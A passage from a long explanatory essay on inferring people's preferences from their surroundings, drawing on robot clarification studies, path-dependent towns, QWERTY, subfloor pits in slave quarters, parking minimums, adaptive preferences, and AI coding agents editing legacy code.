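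The choice of questions mattered a lot. A language model that decided for itself what to ask used more than seven questions on average and reached only 39%. APRICOT still failed in 42% of cases, and it can succeed only if one of its five candidate preferences is equivalent to the true one. The user was also played by a language model that had a written preference to consult, whereas a real person may never have thought about where she wants the yoghurt.

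An answer can reduce a robot's uncertainty without helping it with the current task. Learning which shelf someone prefers for fish doesn't help today if there is no fish to put away. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant therefore estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble to the user. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that the cereal goes on the left, and that a correct placement earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. It would average 0.6 points by acting now and 1 point by acting after a reliable answer, so it should ask if the inconvenience to the user amounts to less than 0.4 points. If she could easily move the box herself, it may be better to act and let her correct any mistake.

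Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the assistant satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than the one that asked selectively. These figures compare ways of asking, so they don't show how much asking adds to what an assistant could learn by looking at the user's kitchen.

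In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people tidied everyday objects in a laboratory furnished like a home, wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In the others, the robot asked questions either while they were tidying or afterwards.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the burden of keeping track of what information the robot still needed at 4.67 when they had to decide for themselves what to tell it, and at 2.72 when it asked during the task. When it asked afterwards, they reported having to think back more about what they had done (5.33, versus 3.56 when it asked during the task). Eleven of the 18 preferred questions during tidying, although some found them disruptive. One participant realised only when asked that the robot needed information about what a laptop was for, and said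 that they would hardly ever volunteer an object's use or usual location. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers helped a robot put things in the right place.

### Shelves that nobody arranged on purpose

Every arrangement in PARSEC was a deliberate choice. The workers had been asked to arrange the objects, they had no other chores to do at the same time, and nobody else was using the shelves. In a real pantry, a tin may be at the front because it was put in last, and the flour may be on the floor because the bag was heavy. A couple's shelves may be a compromise that neither would have chosen. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future work.

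Ramachandruni and Chernova acknowledge that an odd placement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM. Collin and Ayub tested the effect of such slips by moving one object in five, or two in ten, to the wrong surface in the current scene. The systems' overall scores changed by no more than 0.014. This suggests that isolated mistakes do little harm, but a lot of household mess is regular. If people drop their letters beside the front door whenever they come in, five observations of the hall may all show letters there. A robot could reasonably predict that the next letter will end up by the door, but it would be wrong to conclude that anybody wants it there.

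In *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025), people from 74 households photographed their kitchens and marked where they kept things such as bottle openers, painkillers and screwdrivers. Three strangers then looked at the photographs and guessed the right drawer or cupboard 27%, 36% and 38% of the time. The best AI system was right 23% of the time, and random guessing 6%. The AI models tested are now well out of date, but the strangers' scores suggest that general knowledge about kitchens is often not enough to find an item without some evidence of the particular household's habits.

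*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest benchmarks, largely avoids the problem. It tests robots in 50 simulated home layouts, and when a task depends on what the user likes, the robot receives that information as part of the task. This makes sense for testing whether a robot can act on a preference, but it doesn't test whether the robot can discover one.

None of these studies inferred preferences from people's own homes and then asked the residents whether the inferences were right. Levi Richter and colleagues came closest, but they asked where things were, not where people wanted them. A researcher could return to the same kitchens with a robot's guesses and ask residents about both. A resident might keep her screwdrivers in the second drawer even though she has been meaning to move them to the garage for years.

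## Towns that outlived the reason for their location

Towns can stay where they are long after the reason for building them there has gone, because a family that leaves for a better site also leaves its neighbours, shops and jobs. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that what exists now depends on earlier events and not just on present conditions.

Richmond, Virginia, stands at the falls of the James River. In colonial times, ocean-going ships could sail up the river only as far as the falls. Tobacco growers farther inland sent their crop down in canoe-like boats called bateaux. These were slow and clumsy, so the boatmen wanted to unload as soon as they reached the ships. The falls became a marketplace, and the trade there attracted financial services. By the middle of the nineteenth century, canals, locks and railways had made the bateaux obsolete, but Richmond remained.

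### Where rivers cross the fall line

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied many places like Richmond. Portage means carrying a boat or its cargo overland around an obstacle, and they use the word loosely for all the business that such obstacles created. Many of their sites lie on the fall line, the boundary in the eastern and southern United States between the upland Piedmont and the flat coastal plain. Rivers usually have their last rapids before the sea at this line. Philadelphia, Washington and Augusta stand where rivers cross it.

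The fall line is a good test of whether towns grew where boats had to stop, because the land changes only gradually across it. A site at the rapids is much like one 30 miles up or down the same river, except that the rapids used to stop boats. Population density along these rivers peaks near the fall line. The Mississippi is an exception that fits this explanation, because it carries so much water that no rapids form where it crosses the line, and no city grew there.

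Bleakley and Lin counted every point where a major river crosses the fall line as a portage site, whether or not they could confirm that anyone had traded there. A list of known trading posts would have favoured places that had prospered enough for someone to record their history. They then compared areas within 15 miles of a crossing with other areas in the same river basin, controlling for any general advantage of being near a river or the fall line.

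Areas near a portage site were an estimated 1.7 times as bright at night, and their population density was about 2.5 times as high when measured by county and 3 times as high when measured by census tract, a smaller unit. These ratios come from estimated differences of 0.50, 0.91 and 1.11 on a logarithmic scale (e^0.50 ≈ 1.7, e^0.91 ≈ 2.5, e^1.11 ≈ 3.0). Bleakley and Lin describe them as increases of 50% to 110%, but logarithmic differences approximate percentage increases only when they are small.

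Portage sites should also have done better where more goods came down the river. The researchers measured this trade roughly, by the area of land the river drains above the falls. A 10% larger area went with about 4% higher density at the site today. Augusta, on the Savannah River, has a large area upstream. The next river to the southwest, the Ogeechee, has a small one, and the town at its falls is about a tenth of Augusta's size, although it was briefly the capital of Georgia. Falls could also power mills, but allowing for water power changed most of the estimates little.

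### Old buildings or other people

The work that created these towns disappeared. In 1880 the average fall-line county had 13.1% of all the water-transport jobs along its river, including those at the seaport. By 1930 it had 2.6%. Yet the towns' advantage in population density over their surroundings was about 1.6 times as large in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870.

These towns may have survived because earlier generations left houses, railways and other durable things that were too useful to abandon, even though nobody would build them there now. Or they may have survived because people and firms benefit from being near each other, so newcomers go where others already are. If people stayed because of the old buildings, portage towns should have declined as the buildings wore out. They should also have had an unusually large stock of cheap old housing.

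Bleakley and Lin found none of these signs. Homes built before 1940 made up less than 15% of the housing in portage counties in 1990, compared with 20% in the other counties. Portage counties had about as many homes as equally dense counties elsewhere, at similar rents and prices. They had slightly more railways and interstate highways, but the differences could easily be due to chance. They also did not have more residents born in the state, which might have suggested that family ties kept people there.

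Bleakley and Lin conclude that the attraction of being near other people better explains why such towns lasted, though they can't rule out some important asset they didn't measure. Richmond's trade fits their conclusion. Coal from the interior had stopped there only to change boats, so once the railway arrived, it went straight past the city to the coast. Tobacco kept coming because Richmond was already where people traded and processed it.

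Bleakley and Lin doubt that moving Richmond up or down the James would bring large benefits, since the other sites are so similar. But they allow that Chicago might be better placed for transferring freight if it were at least 30 miles to the southeast.

### Roman towns in Britain and France

*Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014) compares Britain with France after the fall of Rome to test whether history can also keep people in places that are clearly worse. Both had similar Roman towns. In 16 major towns in Britain, the number of occupied rooms in private buildings fell by about 90% between the early fourth and early fifth centuries, and reached zero by the middle of the fifth. Britain then had no functioning towns until about 600. In France, many towns shrank but survived.

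Michaels and Rauch divided the land into one-kilometre squares and marked 74 Roman towns in Britain and 167 in France. They calculated how much more likely Roman sites were than other places to have a later town within 5 km. For example, if 40% of Roman sites had a later town nearby and 2% of other places did, the ratio would be 20. A country with more towns will have more of them near Roman sites by chance, and the ratio adjusts for this.

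From 700 to 1700, the ratio was about 7 to 13 in Britain and 20 to 40 in France for several kinds of evidence, including bishops' seats, mints and population estimates. The difference is still visible. The Economic History Society's research summary *BAD LOCATIONS* (2018) notes that only three of Britain's 20 largest cities are near the site of a Roman town, compared with 16 of France's.

Meanwhile, the best places for a town had changed. Michaels and Rauch explain that roads linked Roman towns and let the army move quickly. In the Middle Ages the roads were worse, and new ships with shallow hulls could sail up rivers from the sea. Towns therefore gained more from coastal access, which the researchers define as being within 5 km of the coast or of a navigable river that flows to the sea. The share of towns with coastal access rose in Britain from 52% in Roman times to 77% in 1086–1200, while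 in France it fell from 54% to 51%.

The difference probably mattered. In both countries, towns that had coastal access in 1200 grew almost 10 percentage points faster per century until 1800. Many French towns without coastal access were within 25 km of a place that had it. Michaels and Rauch estimated that if all of France's larger towns had had coastal access, their total population in 1800 would have been 23–29% higher. The estimate assumes that the access itself caused the faster growth, but towns on the water may have had other advantages. The abstract of the published version, *Resetting the urban network* (2017), omits the estimate but still concludes that history "trapped many French towns in suboptimal locations".

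Michaels and Rauch's finding about bishops complicates this conclusion. Roman towns in France that had a bishop in the fourth century were more likely than others to survive, while those without one did about as badly as Roman towns in Britain. Michaels and Rauch reply that any advantage a bishop gave a site came from what people had invested there, not from its geography. That is true, but a family that wanted to live near the cathedral may have been content with a town that was bad for shipping. Population growth shows which sites were good for trade, but only indirectly where people wanted to live.

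### Everyone prefers B and everyone stays at A

People can stay in a place that none of them would choose if they were starting over. Suppose, for example, that 101 people live at A, which floods. B is nearby, on higher ground, and everyone values it 4 points more for that reason. Each person also gains 0.1 points for every other person living in the same place.

- If everyone stays at A, each person gets 0 + 100 × 0.1 = 10 points.
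- If one person moves to B alone, she gets 4 + 0 = 4 points.
- If everyone moves to B, each person gets 4 + 100 × 0.1 = 14 points.

All 101 people would rather live together at B, but anyone who moves there alone loses six points. Once 31 people live at B, everyone still at A would do better by joining them. But those 31 would be worse off than before they moved until more people came, so nobody wants to be among the first.

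Michaels and Rauch's model has the same structure. A town stays on a poor site when people gain more from being in a town (here 10 points) than from being on the better site (4 points). If the sites are almost equally good, as they probably are along the James, the town still stays, but nobody loses much.

Suppose an observer sees everyone at A and wants to know which site they prefer. She starts with even odds that A is worth 4 points more than B or that B is worth 4 points more than A. She also assumes that the residents are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that each chooses a site without regard to the others. Under these assumptions, someone who preferred B would stay at A only 1.8% of the time. After seeing two people stay, the observer is more than 99.9% sure that they prefer A, when in fact they prefer B.

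If an observer knows how much people value having neighbours, she realises that someone who prefers B would still stay at A 99.75% of the time, as long as everyone else was there. Even if all 101 residents reconsider in turn and stay, she is only 56% sure that they prefer A, so she has learned very little about the two sites.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists disagree about how often people get stuck like this. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists could use them. Retraining was expensive, so the layout stayed the standard even though a better one may have come along later.

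August Dvorak and William Dealey patented QWERTY's main rival in 1936. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes a 1944 US Navy study in which 14 typists needed an average of 52 hours of training on the new layout to match their old QWERTY speeds. By the end of the study, they were 74% faster. However, these are Dvorak's own findings, and some of the gain may have come from the extra practice.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. The size of the advantage matters because retraining takes time. Suppose a typist spends 52 hours retraining and then types 5% faster. She needs to do about 1,100 hours' worth of typing to make up the lost time, or 18 months at two hours a day. If she types 74% faster, she needs about 120 hours' worth, or two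 months. With the smaller gain, many people would sensibly keep QWERTY even if both layouts were equally easy for beginners to learn.

A typist today also has less need to wait for others to switch. According to Wikipedia's *Dvorak keyboard layout*, most major operating systems include the layout, so she can use it on her own computer without persuading her employer to buy new machines. Most people still don't switch, which suggests that retraining, or lack of interest, now matters more than the need to switch together. It doesn't show which layout they would choose if they were starting from scratch.

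Later research has supported David's point that history can decide between alternatives, but has found fewer cases in which the outcome was worse than the alternatives. Redding, Sturm and Wolf reported in 2011 that the division of Germany had a lasting effect on the location of its main airport hub, but the new location seems no worse than the alternatives. The same seems true of portage towns. France's inland towns are better candidates for towns stuck in bad locations, but Michaels and Rauch describe such evidence as rare.

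History may also have little effect on where cities grow if geography offers few good sites. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War soon returned to their earlier growth. Bleakley and Lin suggest that Japan's terrain is so varied that there may be few other good sites for a large city. The American South and Midwest are flatter, so many places would have suited a city equally well.

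### Three readings of a surviving structure

When something has lasted a long time, there are at least three explanations for why it is still there:

- Its original purpose still holds. For example, a harbour town may still have ships to shelter.
- A new purpose has replaced the old one. At some portage sites, builders adapted the works of a disused canal to carry water to mills. On a recent-history account of function, powering mills is then what those works are for, and moving boats explains only their origin.
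- Nobody wants it as it is, but changing it would cost too much or would require everyone to change together.

Maintenance does little to show whether a town has outlived the reason for its location, because residents would repair a leaking roof wherever the town was. Neglect is more informative, since it suggests that people no longer have much use for a thing. Things people have built to make up for a bad location are also informative. For example, France now has more than 1,880 km of canals that people began digging between 1200 and 1800, evidently because they wanted water transport in places that didn't have it.

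New building is evidence that people aren't staying only to use what their predecessors left. But they may still be staying because moving is worthwhile only if everyone moves together, since a newcomer to the example would also build her house at A. If houses sell for less than they would cost to build, old buildings are probably keeping people there. High prices show that people will pay to live among the others at A, but are weak evidence of whether they like the site itself.

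A town's destruction can help show whether people value the site itself or stay because others live there, but only if the destruction is thorough. After a modern war, owners still have their land and roads still lead to the ruins, so people may return to a place they wouldn't have chosen afresh. In post-Roman Britain, Roman property rights had lapsed, but old roads, walls and saints' tombs still drew people back to some sites. Londoners traded outside the empty Roman city for about two centuries, until Viking raids drove them back behind its walls. People who return may therefore want only what remains of the old town. If they settle somewhere else instead, as many did in Britain, the old site probably no longer suited them.

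People who return to a site don't necessarily restore what was on it. Gauthiez compared the plans of Roman cities with modern plans of the same cities and found that the old streets survive well in northern Italy and around Naples, but generally poorly elsewhere, including in England. An observer may therefore need to explain a city's location and its streets separately.

An observer who can speak to the residents has an easier test, provided she asks two questions. In the example, all the residents will say no if she asks whether they would move to B, but yes if she asks whether they would move if everyone else came too.

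## Plantation quarters and parking required by law

The residents of A stayed because they would have lost their neighbours if they had left on their own. Nobody forced them to live there. Other people live in surroundings that somebody with power over them chose. An observer who wants to learn about those people has to work out whose goals the surroundings reflect.

Slave quarters and legally required car parks both raise this problem, though slaveholders owned people and held them by violence, which differs in kind from a planning rule that makes property companies spend money on parking. The comparison is useful only because the two cases offer different ways to detect compulsion. Archaeologists can look for small changes that enslaved residents made for themselves, while researchers studying parking can see what builders do after a council lifts the rule.

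### Behind a wall in Cuba

Santa Ana de Biajacas was a coffee plantation in Cuba, which had the largest slave society in the Spanish empire. The plantation's owner kept the enslaved workers behind a massive masonry wall. In *Slavery Behind The Wall*, Singleton (2015) explores how Cuban planters used buildings to impose a social hierarchy on the people they enslaved. Inside the wall, the workers built their own houses, formed communities, celebrated, gambled and hid runaways.

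Suppose an observer treated the residents as Shah and colleagues treated Alice, and assumed that they could go where they liked. Because the residents stayed inside the wall year after year, the observer would conclude that they were happy there.

The effort put into the wall could also mislead her. A person who stacks a house of cards almost certainly wants it to stand, but enslaved workers may well have built this wall themselves, in which case their labour is evidence of what the owner wanted. The houses inside are better evidence of the residents' wishes, although the residents could build only where the owner had confined them.

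### Pits under the cabin floor

Enslaved people in Virginia dug pits under the floors of their cabins. Samford (2000), in *Power Runs in Many Channels*, compared 103 of these pits, dating from the late seventeenth to the mid-nineteenth century. Most were rectangular or oval, and they averaged about half a metre deep. One house at Kingsmill, a plantation near Williamsburg, had 20.

Sometimes the pits are all that remains of a house. At Site 8 on Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's plantation, archaeologists have located three houses that are known only from their pits, according to the *Site 8* page of DAACS, an online archive about slavery.

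Residents may have dug some of the holes for clay to seal log walls and coat stick chimneys. This can't explain every pit, because the Kingsmill house with 20 pits had a timber frame and a brick chimney. Samford also points out that people could have reshaped a clay hole for storage, which would have removed the evidence of its first use. The other main explanations are that the pits held food, personal belongings or shrine objects.

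The evidence that pits stored food is strongest for those in front of the fireplace. Frederick Douglass remembered that his grandmother kept sweet potatoes in such a hole, and Booker T. Washington described a similar one in the middle of the cabin where he lived as a child. Residents had repaired or recut 79% of the hearth pits in Samford's sample, compared with 33% of pits in corners and 10% elsewhere. At Utopia, another quarter near Williamsburg, the residents of one house dug 11 pits by the hearth in five phases, so they evidently thought the spot was worth the repeated work.

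Modern guides recommend a depth of ten feet for a completely stable temperature, and none of the pits was deeper than four. But sweet potatoes keep best in warmer, drier conditions than most vegetables, so a pit near the fire might have suited them. Soil from two hearth pits at Utopia contained cereal pollen, along with extra grass pollen that may have come from packing material, and one also had starch grains of a shape common in sweet potatoes and maize. Two corner pits had no starch or cereal pollen. Four pits make a small sample, but the results fit the explanation that people stored sweet potatoes by the hearth.

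Texas Beyond History's *Excavation of the Storage Pit* also suggests that a pit by the fireplace of the Williams house, where a freed family lived after emancipation, was probably a potato cellar. If free people dug such pits too, hiding things from an owner can't have been the only reason for them.

### A padlock and seven shells

But hiding things was probably one of the reasons. In 1770 the Virginia planter Landon Carter was missing a pot of butter and sent a man to search all the "holes and boxes" of the people he suspected. The butter turned up in a loft, but Carter evidently knew about the holes.

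Residents may also have wanted to protect their belongings from each other. William & Mary's *Subfloor Pits* describes the archaeologist Fraser Neiman's view that the pits worked like safe-deposit boxes. Owners often made unrelated people share a house, and each needed somewhere safe to keep things. A pit in the floor would have been fairly secure, since the others in the room would notice a stranger lifting the boards. One pit at Carter's Grove, a plantation near Williamsburg, contained a wooden box with a padlock and key, along with part of a saddle.

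If Neiman's explanation is right, people who lived with relatives they trusted would have needed fewer pits. Pits did become fewer and smaller once owners housed families together. DAACS records four pits under an early barracks-style quarter at Monticello. Log dwellings replaced that quarter in the 1790s. In *Houses and Households at Monticello's Site 8*, Bon-Harper and Neiman use the differences among pits to judge how much the residents of a house shared storage.

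Samford reports a suggestion that planters in the early nineteenth century raised cabins on piers partly to discourage pits, because a hole under a raised floor was harder to reach and visible from outside. Plantation reformers also recommended raised floors for health. A fall in the number of pits could therefore mean that fewer people wanted them or that raised floors kept people from having them.

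Samford argues that some other pits were shrines. Many people enslaved in Virginia came from West Africa, where households kept shrines to their ancestors. Many of them were Igbo, from what is now Nigeria. In a corner pit at Utopia, somebody had built a low platform of earth and set out seven large fossil scallop shells, three cow bones and pieces of tobacco pipe. All these objects were white, a colour the Igbo associate with the spirit world. Most of the pollen in the soil seemed to come from grapes, and Samford suggests somebody had poured wine there as an offering.

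Some of these details are weaker evidence than they look. The pollen may instead have come from New Jersey tea, a shrub whose leaves Americans used as a tea substitute during the Revolution. Samford writes that the residents went to considerable trouble to get the shells, because the nearest fossil deposit was five miles away, but also that such shells are common on local river beaches. Even so, it is hard to explain why anyone would build a platform and arrange shells on it if the pit was only for storage or rubbish.

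Samford identifies four pits as shrines with some confidence and five more as possible shrines. The argument often depends on usable objects found at the bottom of a pit. Samford reasons that people with so few possessions were unlikely to leave a good bottle or tool behind by accident. But enslaved people didn't choose when to leave. Utopia's last residents probably left in 1784, when Frances Bray Burwell died and her relatives took them back as property. People who had to move at short notice might have left a bottle where they normally kept it.

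Ordinary tools could also be offerings, so similar objects can lead to different conclusions. Samford interprets a hoe in one pit as part of a shrine because it lay near a broken bottle containing bone and eggshell. Somebody may have "lost" a hoe found in another pit on purpose, to get a short rest from field work.

### Eleven thousand objects from somebody else

Whether a pit held potatoes, a saddle or an offering, whoever dug it had used one of their few choices to make the house serve their own purposes. Jeon and colleagues' formula implies that a choice is evidence only relative to the options a person had. A carefully repaired pit therefore suggests that the residents wanted somewhere to keep things in the house they had, but not that they wanted to live there.

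An observer who gave more weight to large or expensive things would learn mostly what the owners wanted. She would notice the wall at Santa Ana de Biajacas long before a hole in a floor, and she would learn little about the people inside the wall however carefully she measured it.

Counting objects could mislead her too. In the Kingsmill house with 20 pits, six had filled up by about 1760, while enslaved people still lived there. Those six contained 1,540 objects, and most of the pottery was coarse. The other 14, filled after the residents had gone, contained 10,935 objects, including Chinese porcelain, crystal wine glasses and military buttons. Samford thinks British soldiers threw these things away in 1781, or a new owner's workers did while clearing up the main house. So about 88% of the objects in the house's pits probably came from people other than its residents.

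Size alone doesn't show whose goal a thing served, because residents sometimes influenced the larger layout too. The houses at Utopia in the early eighteenth century stood around a courtyard, much like a West African family compound of the time. One enslaved man in eighteenth-century Virginia described his pleasure at building his home on a site he had chosen. Small things can also serve the owner. A bolt costs the same on either side of a cabin door, but residents can use it to keep people out only if it is on the inside.

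### What builders did in Seattle and Buffalo

Many American cities require home builders to provide a minimum number of off-street parking spaces, often at least one per home. *The Impacts of Minimum Parking Requirements*, a review of research, explains that these rules can make parking easier to find and prevent overcrowding at the kerb, but can also impose substantial costs. They may mainly benefit neighbours who already park on the street, while the buyers of new flats pay for the extra spaces. A car park beside a block of flats is therefore good evidence that the city wanted parking there, but weaker evidence that the buyers did.

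Before 2012, Seattle required at least one parking space per home almost everywhere outside downtown. It then dropped the requirement for blocks of flats in its densest centres, and in smaller centres close to frequent public transport. It halved the requirement along other major transit routes.

*How Developers Respond to Parking Reform* (Gabbe, Pierce and Clowers, 2020) examines 868 developments that the city approved over the next five years. These developments included nearly all the new blocks of flats and mixed-use buildings, and had 60,361 homes and 39,350 parking spaces.

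| Spaces required per home | What developers built |
|---|---|
| None | Nearly 30% built no parking, and the average was 0.49 spaces per home |
| 0.5 | Nearly 88% built less than the old rules required |
| 1 | More than two-thirds built exactly one space per home, and the rest built more |

Where the city had relaxed the rules, developers built 40% less parking than the old rules would have required, or almost 18,000 fewer spaces. At an assumed $30,000 per space, the change saved $537 million in construction costs.

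As the bottom row of the table shows, a researcher can have reason to suspect compulsion even if the rule never changes. Buildings differ in size, price and location, so developers who were free to choose would probably provide different amounts of parking. If most of them build exactly the legal minimum, many are probably doing so because the law requires it. Developers might also choose one space per home because it is a round number, but the average of 0.49 where the city required nothing suggests that they didn't all favour it. Those areas were denser and had better public transport, which accounts for some of the difference. When Gabbe and colleagues allowed for such factors, the legal requirement was still the best predictor of how much parking a developer built.

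About 70% of developments in the areas without a requirement still included some parking. Across the city, about two-thirds of developments provided more than the new rules required. Developers built more parking where land was expensive, apparently because they thought richer buyers expected it. The old rule had made developers build more parking than they would have chosen, but many would have built some anyway.

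Buffalo, New York, went further and removed its parking requirements citywide in 2017. Sightline Institute (2023), a think tank that favours such reforms, says the city wanted to bring derelict historic buildings and vacant lots back into use. Seattle was growing fast and short of homes. If builders in both cities cut back on parking, a housing boom can't fully explain why.

Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler (2021), in *Minus Minimums*, studied 36 major developments that went through Buffalo's permit process in the two years after the change. In 47% of them, developers provided less parking than the old rules had required. Projects that combined homes with shops or offices together had 53% fewer spaces than the old minimum, while single-use projects together exceeded it.

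These percentages are rough because they come from only 36 projects, and developers may have designed some of the buildings before the rules changed. The projects that kept their parking are also hard to interpret, since their developers may have judged correctly that buyers or customers wanted it, or may have followed habit.

Someone other than the city may also have put pressure on them. SSTI's *Seattle’s reduced parking minimums cut 18,000 stalls and saved over $500 million* (2021) mentions a common claim that lenders refuse to finance buildings with too little parking. Its author, who sat on a planning commission in Madison, Wisconsin, is sceptical because many buildings there with little or no parking had found financing. If some lenders do refuse, though, a builder may still not be free to build less parking after the city repeals its rule.

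### How much a parking space proves

Suppose an observer sees extra parking spaces beside a new block of flats and wonders whether buyers want them. Before she looked, she thought the probability was 0.2. A free builder supplies the spaces with probability 0.9 if buyers want them and 0.05 if they don't. A compelled builder supplies them with probability 0.95 either way. (All of these numbers are invented.)

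- If she is sure that the builder was free, seeing the spaces raises her belief to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.
- If she thinks compulsion is as likely as not, she averages the two kinds of builder. The spaces then have a probability of 0.925 if buyers want them and 0.5 if they don't, so her belief rises only to (0.2 × 0.925) / (0.2 × 0.925 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32.
- If she is sure that the builder was compelled, the two likelihoods are equal and her belief stays at 0.2.

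Even a modest suspicion of compulsion makes a big difference. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the builder was compelled, seeing the spaces leaves her with roughly even odds that the builder wanted them. The spaces are also evidence about the rule. If she initially gave compulsion a probability of 0.5, seeing them raises it to 0.81.

Looking at more buildings wouldn't help her, just as watching Bob for longer didn't reveal what he thought of his messy floor. Suppose she sees ten blocks with extra spaces on a street where the builders were either all free to choose or all bound by one rule. Her belief that buyers want the spaces falls from 0.32 to 0.28, because the uniformity of the street makes a rule more likely. Ten compelled builders would all supply the spaces with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, but ten free ones would do so with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, even if buyers wanted them.

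One building built after a parking requirement is repealed gives more evidence of what builders want than a whole street built under the requirement. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.2 that builders want the extra spaces would lower it to about 0.03 if the new building leaves them out, or raise it to 0.82 if it includes them.

In this case she could also check the city's zoning code for a rule. Pressure from a lender would be harder to discover. She needs no calculation for the people at Santa Ana de Biajacas. They had to live behind the wall whatever they wanted, so the fact that they lived there is no evidence that they preferred it.

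### Wanting what was available

The calculation treats buyers' wishes as fixed, but the parking rules may have helped form them. Gabbe and colleagues write that an oversupply of parking leads people to own more cars and drive more. Someone whose first flat came with a parking space may have bought a car, then taken a job she can reach only by driving. When the city repeals the rule, she will want a space with her next flat too. A developer who builds one is responding to a real wish, but she might not have had that wish if the city had never required parking.

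Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have adjusted to the options they had. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't choose to change its mind, unlike a person who deliberately trains herself to be content with what she has. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to the country and learns to enjoy it will probably still enjoy it when she is free to return to the city, but if she liked it only because the city was out of reach, her preference may reverse.

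This suggests a test much like repealing a parking rule, where we make the other option available and see whether the person still turns it down. But the test may take a long time to work, because a person who has spent decades without an option may not know what she would do with it, or may have arranged the rest of her life around not having it.

Martha Nussbaum proposed a standard that doesn't depend on what people currently want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described women in India who had come to see poor nutrition, or lower pay than men, as normal. If a government asked only whether these women were satisfied, it might decide that nothing needed to change. Nussbaum listed things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being in good health and moving about freely. An observer could use this list to question a wish formed under bad conditions, but someone still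 has to decide what goes on it.

Critics object that it is paternalistic to discount people's wishes in this way. An outsider may call a wish adaptive merely because she doesn't share it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people use the idea to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. The objection is especially serious for an observer who has seen only a room, because she may see what limited the occupant without knowing what the occupant thinks about it.

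Serene Khader tried to answer the objection in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). On her account, a preference calls for concern only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for her, and would probably change under better ones. Khader doesn't conclude that people with such preferences can't make their own decisions. A woman who always eats after everyone else may do so to keep the peace with relatives she depends on, not because she believes she deserves less food. Khader therefore thinks anyone who hopes to help should work out with her what is wrong and what to do about it.

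Most household cases are much less serious, but the same two mistakes are possible. Suppose a retired sailor sleeps in a narrow bunk, as he did for 30 years in the navy. A robot might replace it with a double bed because the navy had chosen his bunks for him, which would override a wish that is now his own. Or it might take the bunk as proof of what he likes and never mention double beds. It could instead offer to let him try one for a week, and keep the bunk until he has decided.

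## Old software and the agents that edit it

A programmer who finds a strange piece of code often can't ask its author, who may have left years ago, the way a robot can ask the retired sailor about his bunk. Programmers call the rule for this situation Chesterton's fence. In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. One reformer wants to clear it away because he sees no use for it. A wiser one tells him to find out what it is for, then come back for permission.

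The rule matters more now that AI agents edit so much code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of repositories on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had adopted such agents by February 2026. A repository holds a project's files and usually a record of every change to them.

### Two repairs that look alike

Jedi, a tool that helps programmers complete lines of Python, used to contain a function that converted stored text from one format to another. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into pieces for language models, contains a few lines that catch a rare error, repair the text and try again. Both pieces of code look needlessly roundabout, and both have a comment explaining them.

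The comment in Jedi explained that Python 2 stored some text in a form that Python 3 did not expect. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers deleted the function when Jedi stopped supporting Python 2.

Tiktoken still needs the lines that repair text containing half of a two-part character code, because the library's fast encoder can't accept such text. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to add a way of encoding text in chunks. The agent kept the existing repair but left it out of the new code, which called the same encoder. Its work passed all 18 functional tests because none of them ran the new code on text with half a code.

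### How Meta removes code and data

Large companies have too much old code for people to investigate every piece. Meta built a system called SCARF to find and remove unused code, including code left over from discontinued products such as the photo-sharing app Moments.

Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) explains that SCARF starts with a dependency graph, a map of which pieces of code refer to which others. If no code still in use refers to a function, directly or indirectly, SCARF can propose deleting it. An earlier version checked each piece separately, so it missed abandoned pieces that refer only to each other. Examining the whole graph let SCARF find these and remove nearly 50% more dead code from one of Meta's largest codebases.

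The graph alone can make unused code look used, or the reverse. A website may have a table that matches addresses to code, so that a request for "/photos/" runs the photo page. The table refers to that code even if nobody has requested the page for years, so SCARF also uses records of which addresses receive requests. A program can also build a function's name as text while it runs and use that name to call the function. This leaves no link in the graph, so SCARF searches the code for names as plain text before it deletes anything.

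Engineers review most of the proposed code deletions, though in some languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to skip this step. For stored data, Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes a slower procedure:

1. SCARF looks for code that refers to a type of data and counts how often production systems read it, ignoring backups.
2. If it finds neither references nor reads, it notifies the responsible team and waits for objections.
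3. It blocks all access for a while, so that anything that still needs the data produces an error.
4. It deletes the data, though many systems keep backups for a time.

SCARF doesn't wait for the team to answer, so silence counts as consent. Blocking access tests whether anyone still needs it, much like moving a chair to see whether its owner moves it back. Engineers can easily restore access if someone complains.

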